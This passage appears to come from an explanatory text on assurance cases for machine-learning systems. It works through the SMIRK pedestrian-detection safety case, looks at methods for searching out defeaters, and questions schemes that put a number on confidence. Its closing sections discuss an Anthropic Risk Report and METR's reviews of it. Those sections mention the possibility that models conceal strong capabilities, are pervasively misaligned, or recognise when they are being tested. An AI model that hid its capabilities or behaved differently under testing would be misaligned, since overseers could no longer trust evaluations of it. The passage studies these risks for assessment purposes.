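None of the limits was derived from a tolerable collision rate. The 93% threshold comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated it in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests, so part of the support for the threshold came from the system they meant to judge with it.

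### What the subgroups reveal

The verification images showed three simulated people. The next table counts only images that contain a person, at any distance.

| Group | Images | Missed by the network alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
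| All three | 202,712 | 4,255 (2.1%) | 7,017 (3.5%) |
| Anyone at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group but show that their results still meet the requirements. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range the requirements cover. The construction worker is a more serious problem. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved him.

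An assessor can estimate the worker's miss rate within 50 metres, which the published results do not give. All three people went through the same scenarios, so he appears in about 29,000 of the images within that distance. The results for the other two people leave at least 2,591 misses for him, a rate of about 9%. The limit is 7%, so the component appears to fail for this group although it passes on average. A likely cause is his clothing, because the training data contained no construction workers. The effect on the running system could be worse than a 9% miss rate, because the system ignores an object in all later images once the anomaly detector has rejected it.

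The anomaly detector also shows why the two hazards need a common measure. It cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but about half of the 330 were children whom the network had found but outlined poorly, so braking for them would have been correct. To decide whether fewer ghost-braking events justify more missed pedestrians, the team would need figures for how often each situation occurs and how much harm it causes, which the case does not contain.

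The number of images also overstates the amount of evidence. The images come from 1,848 simulated walks by three figures, so the sample size for a claim about people of different appearance is closer to three than to 200,000.

The complete system then went through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, only four of which involved the construction worker. It braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two encounters, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost full speed. The test still counted as a pass because the requirement was to start braking. The system also braked every time when the encounters were repeated with small random changes. Even if the 25 encounters had been a random sample of real use, they would show only, with 95% confidence, that the system fails to brake in at most 11% of encounters.

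Several claims in the case are not based on measurements. Workshops and a formal document review support the claim that the model's requirements are adequate. Code reviews and a manual check of sample images support the claim that the data is relevant. The team chose how closely a detection must match the person's outline after discussing some pictures. The claim that SMIRK responds acceptably to unfamiliar objects relies on the human driver braking when SMIRK does not, but nobody tested drivers. Because the companies feared liability, Borg and colleagues also removed most records of which company had contributed what, and acknowledge that this weakens their work.

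The case is useful partly because readers can see its flaws. Most companies do not publish enough data for an outsider to recalculate a subgroup's miss rate.

### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

An assessor who finds a weakness in an argument needs to know what would fix it. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examine the context, evidence and inferences that an argument asserts. Doubt about context concerns the description of the system and its surroundings, such as whether the operational design domain includes everything a car will meet. Doubt about evidence concerns whether a result is correct, and doubt about inference concerns whether a correct result supports the claim.

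SMIRK has all of these problems. Its context assumes at most one pedestrian on the road, which is true in the simulator but not on real roads. The simulator labels the evidence automatically, but it gives all pedestrians the same radar signature, so the radar results are less realistic. The inference from miss rates per image to timely braking fails if the misses cluster within an encounter. To fix these problems, the team would need a wider domain, more realistic radar data and a miss rate per encounter, rather than more images of the same three people.

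### Looking for defeaters

People who build a safety case want it to succeed, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a stricter method for building and assessing assurance cases that is meant to counter this bias. Developers and reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not hold. They record each one and what they did about it.

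For SMIRK, a reviewer might write: "The anomaly detector may reject people whose clothes differ from those in the training data." The team could then break the results down by person and find the cases where SMIRK missed the worker. It could retrain the anomaly detector, exclude roads near construction sites, or accept the remaining risk and record why. If the results had shown no difference between people, they would have refuted the defeater, and the team could have recorded this so that the next reviewer didn't have to repeat the work.

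Bloomfield and Rushby want the search for defeaters to continue until no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is demanding, and nobody can be sure of having met it, but comparing the findings of independent reviewers is one way to estimate how many defeaters remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defeaters and another finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defeaters, so probably found about half of all defeaters, which suggests a total of 20. Together they have found 16, leaving about four. Borg and colleagues used this technique, called capture–recapture, in their document reviews. The estimate is too low if both reviewers notice the same obvious problems and overlook the same subtle ones.

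### Putting a number on confidence

Several researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole argument. The assessor assigns a number to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these numbers into a confidence value for the main claim. Some schemes use Bayesian networks, which need a probability for each claim given the claims below it. Others use forms of evidential reasoning such as subjective logic, which distinguish disbelief from lack of evidence.

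The simplest scheme combines the assessor's confidence in each claim. If an argument needs five claims to be true, the assessor has 95% confidence in each, and the doubts are independent, then confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the assessor doesn't know how the doubts are related, adding them gives a safe limit. With five doubts of 5%, the total doubt is at most 25%, so confidence is at least 75%.

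These numbers fall quickly in a realistic assurance case. SMIRK's has 34 documents, and 99% confidence in each guarantees only 66% confidence that all are sound. A developer could raise the figure by merging documents, without making the car any safer. Averaging avoids this problem but can hide a false claim, which is worse. If nine claims have 99% confidence and the tenth is certainly false, the argument has failed, but the average is still 89%.

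*An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) examined 12 proposals, most of which used Bayesian networks or evidential reasoning. It changed details in the proposers' own examples and found that all 12 techniques could produce implausible results. Proposers had usually supported their technique with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment or a comparison with past systems. The paper concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

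Bloomfield and Rushby first check that each step of the argument is logically valid and that each piece of evidence is strong enough to support its claim. They calculate probabilities only after these checks pass, mainly to see which parts of the case deserve more work. Strong evidence in one place therefore can't hide a broken step elsewhere, as it did in the averaging example. The resulting number may still be inaccurate, because people have to supply the probabilities for the individual claims.

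Trying to quantify confidence in a safety case can be worthwhile even if the resulting figure is not useful. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found confidence hard to quantify but reported that the attempt can improve the case. For example, an assessor who has to choose between 80% and 95% confidence has to explain what doubts remain.

Graydon and Holloway's objection applies much less to a confidence bound from a test, because its 95% comes from the sampling method and not from an assessor's opinion. But both kinds of confidence affect the estimated risk. Suppose a test shows that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and the assessor has a 5% doubt that the test resembled real use. In the worst case, the detector misses everyone if the test did not resemble real use, and the chance that it misses the next pedestrian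 is about 5%. More test encounters would barely change that figure. The assessor should therefore report the bound and the doubts about its assumptions separately, so that readers can see a weak assumption even when the test result is good.

### Checks for an assessor

The following checks do not require a confidence score, and an assessor can make most of them from the documents alone.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
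|---|---|
| Trace each metric to a hazard | A metric with no path to a hazard, such as an average precision score with no account of which errors are dangerous |
| Find out where each threshold came from | Somebody set it after seeing the results, or copied it from another system |
| Compare the requirements with the results tables | The limit or the definition of a failure changes between them |
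| Ask what counts as one trial | Thousands of images from a few journeys or people, with a bound that treats them as independent |
| Compare the test data with planned use | No estimate of how often each condition will occur |
| Ask for the log of all test attempts | Only the successful attempt is on record, or developers used the same test data repeatedly |
| Recalculate results for each important group | A good average with a group that fails, or a group with very few trials |
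| Check the labels of safety-relevant objects | A label error rate higher than the failure rate the team wants to verify |
| Check which version and which parts the team tested | Results for the model without its filters, or from before the last retraining |
| Look at each safeguard's effect on every hazard | The team reports fewer false alarms but not the additional misses |
| Look for shared failures in redundant parts | The calculation multiplies failure probabilities without testing whether the parts fail together |
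| Read the list of defeaters | The list is empty, or the people who built the case closed every entry themselves |
| Ask what would withdraw the approval | No limit on drift, new routes or retraining |

The first two checks should come before the others, because an accurate measurement of the wrong quantity cannot support the claim. A sign of trouble does not always mean the system is unsafe. The developer may have the missing calculation or be able to narrow the claim to conditions the evidence covers.

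### General-purpose models

Several of these checks assume that someone can describe how the system will be used. Paterson and colleagues intend AMLAS mainly for conventional models, not generative ones such as large language models. People use language models for programming, medical questions, fraud and many purposes that the developers never considered. Such a model has no single operational profile, so nobody can calculate a single probability of failure per demand that covers all its uses.

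Developers instead select a few severe harms and argue that the model is unlikely to cause them. In a common form, the inability argument, they claim that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm even if somebody tries to make it do so. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks. To make the probabilities easier to reproduce, they had language models act as the panel in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasons. But models with similar training may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Barrett and colleagues also suggest ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

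Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument's eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

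The claim about pervasive misalignment has four supporting claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. The supporting claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", while the main claim is that it is "very unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable only if the four sources of evidence are at least partly independent. If each source had a one in five chance of being wrongly reassuring, all four would be wrong one time in 625 if they were independent, but one time in five if the same blind spot caused all their errors. One possible blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

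Reviewers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

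The reviewers thus accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it, which matters for the next model. If a delivery vehicle is safe mainly because it cannot exceed walking pace, its safety case fails once somebody fits a faster motor, however well the detector performed before. A developer likewise has to remake an inability argument whenever the model becomes more capable, and needs a threshold that shows when the old argument no longer holds.

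Anthropic has such a threshold for models that automate AI research, which could speed up the development of more capable models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the August report and used extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.
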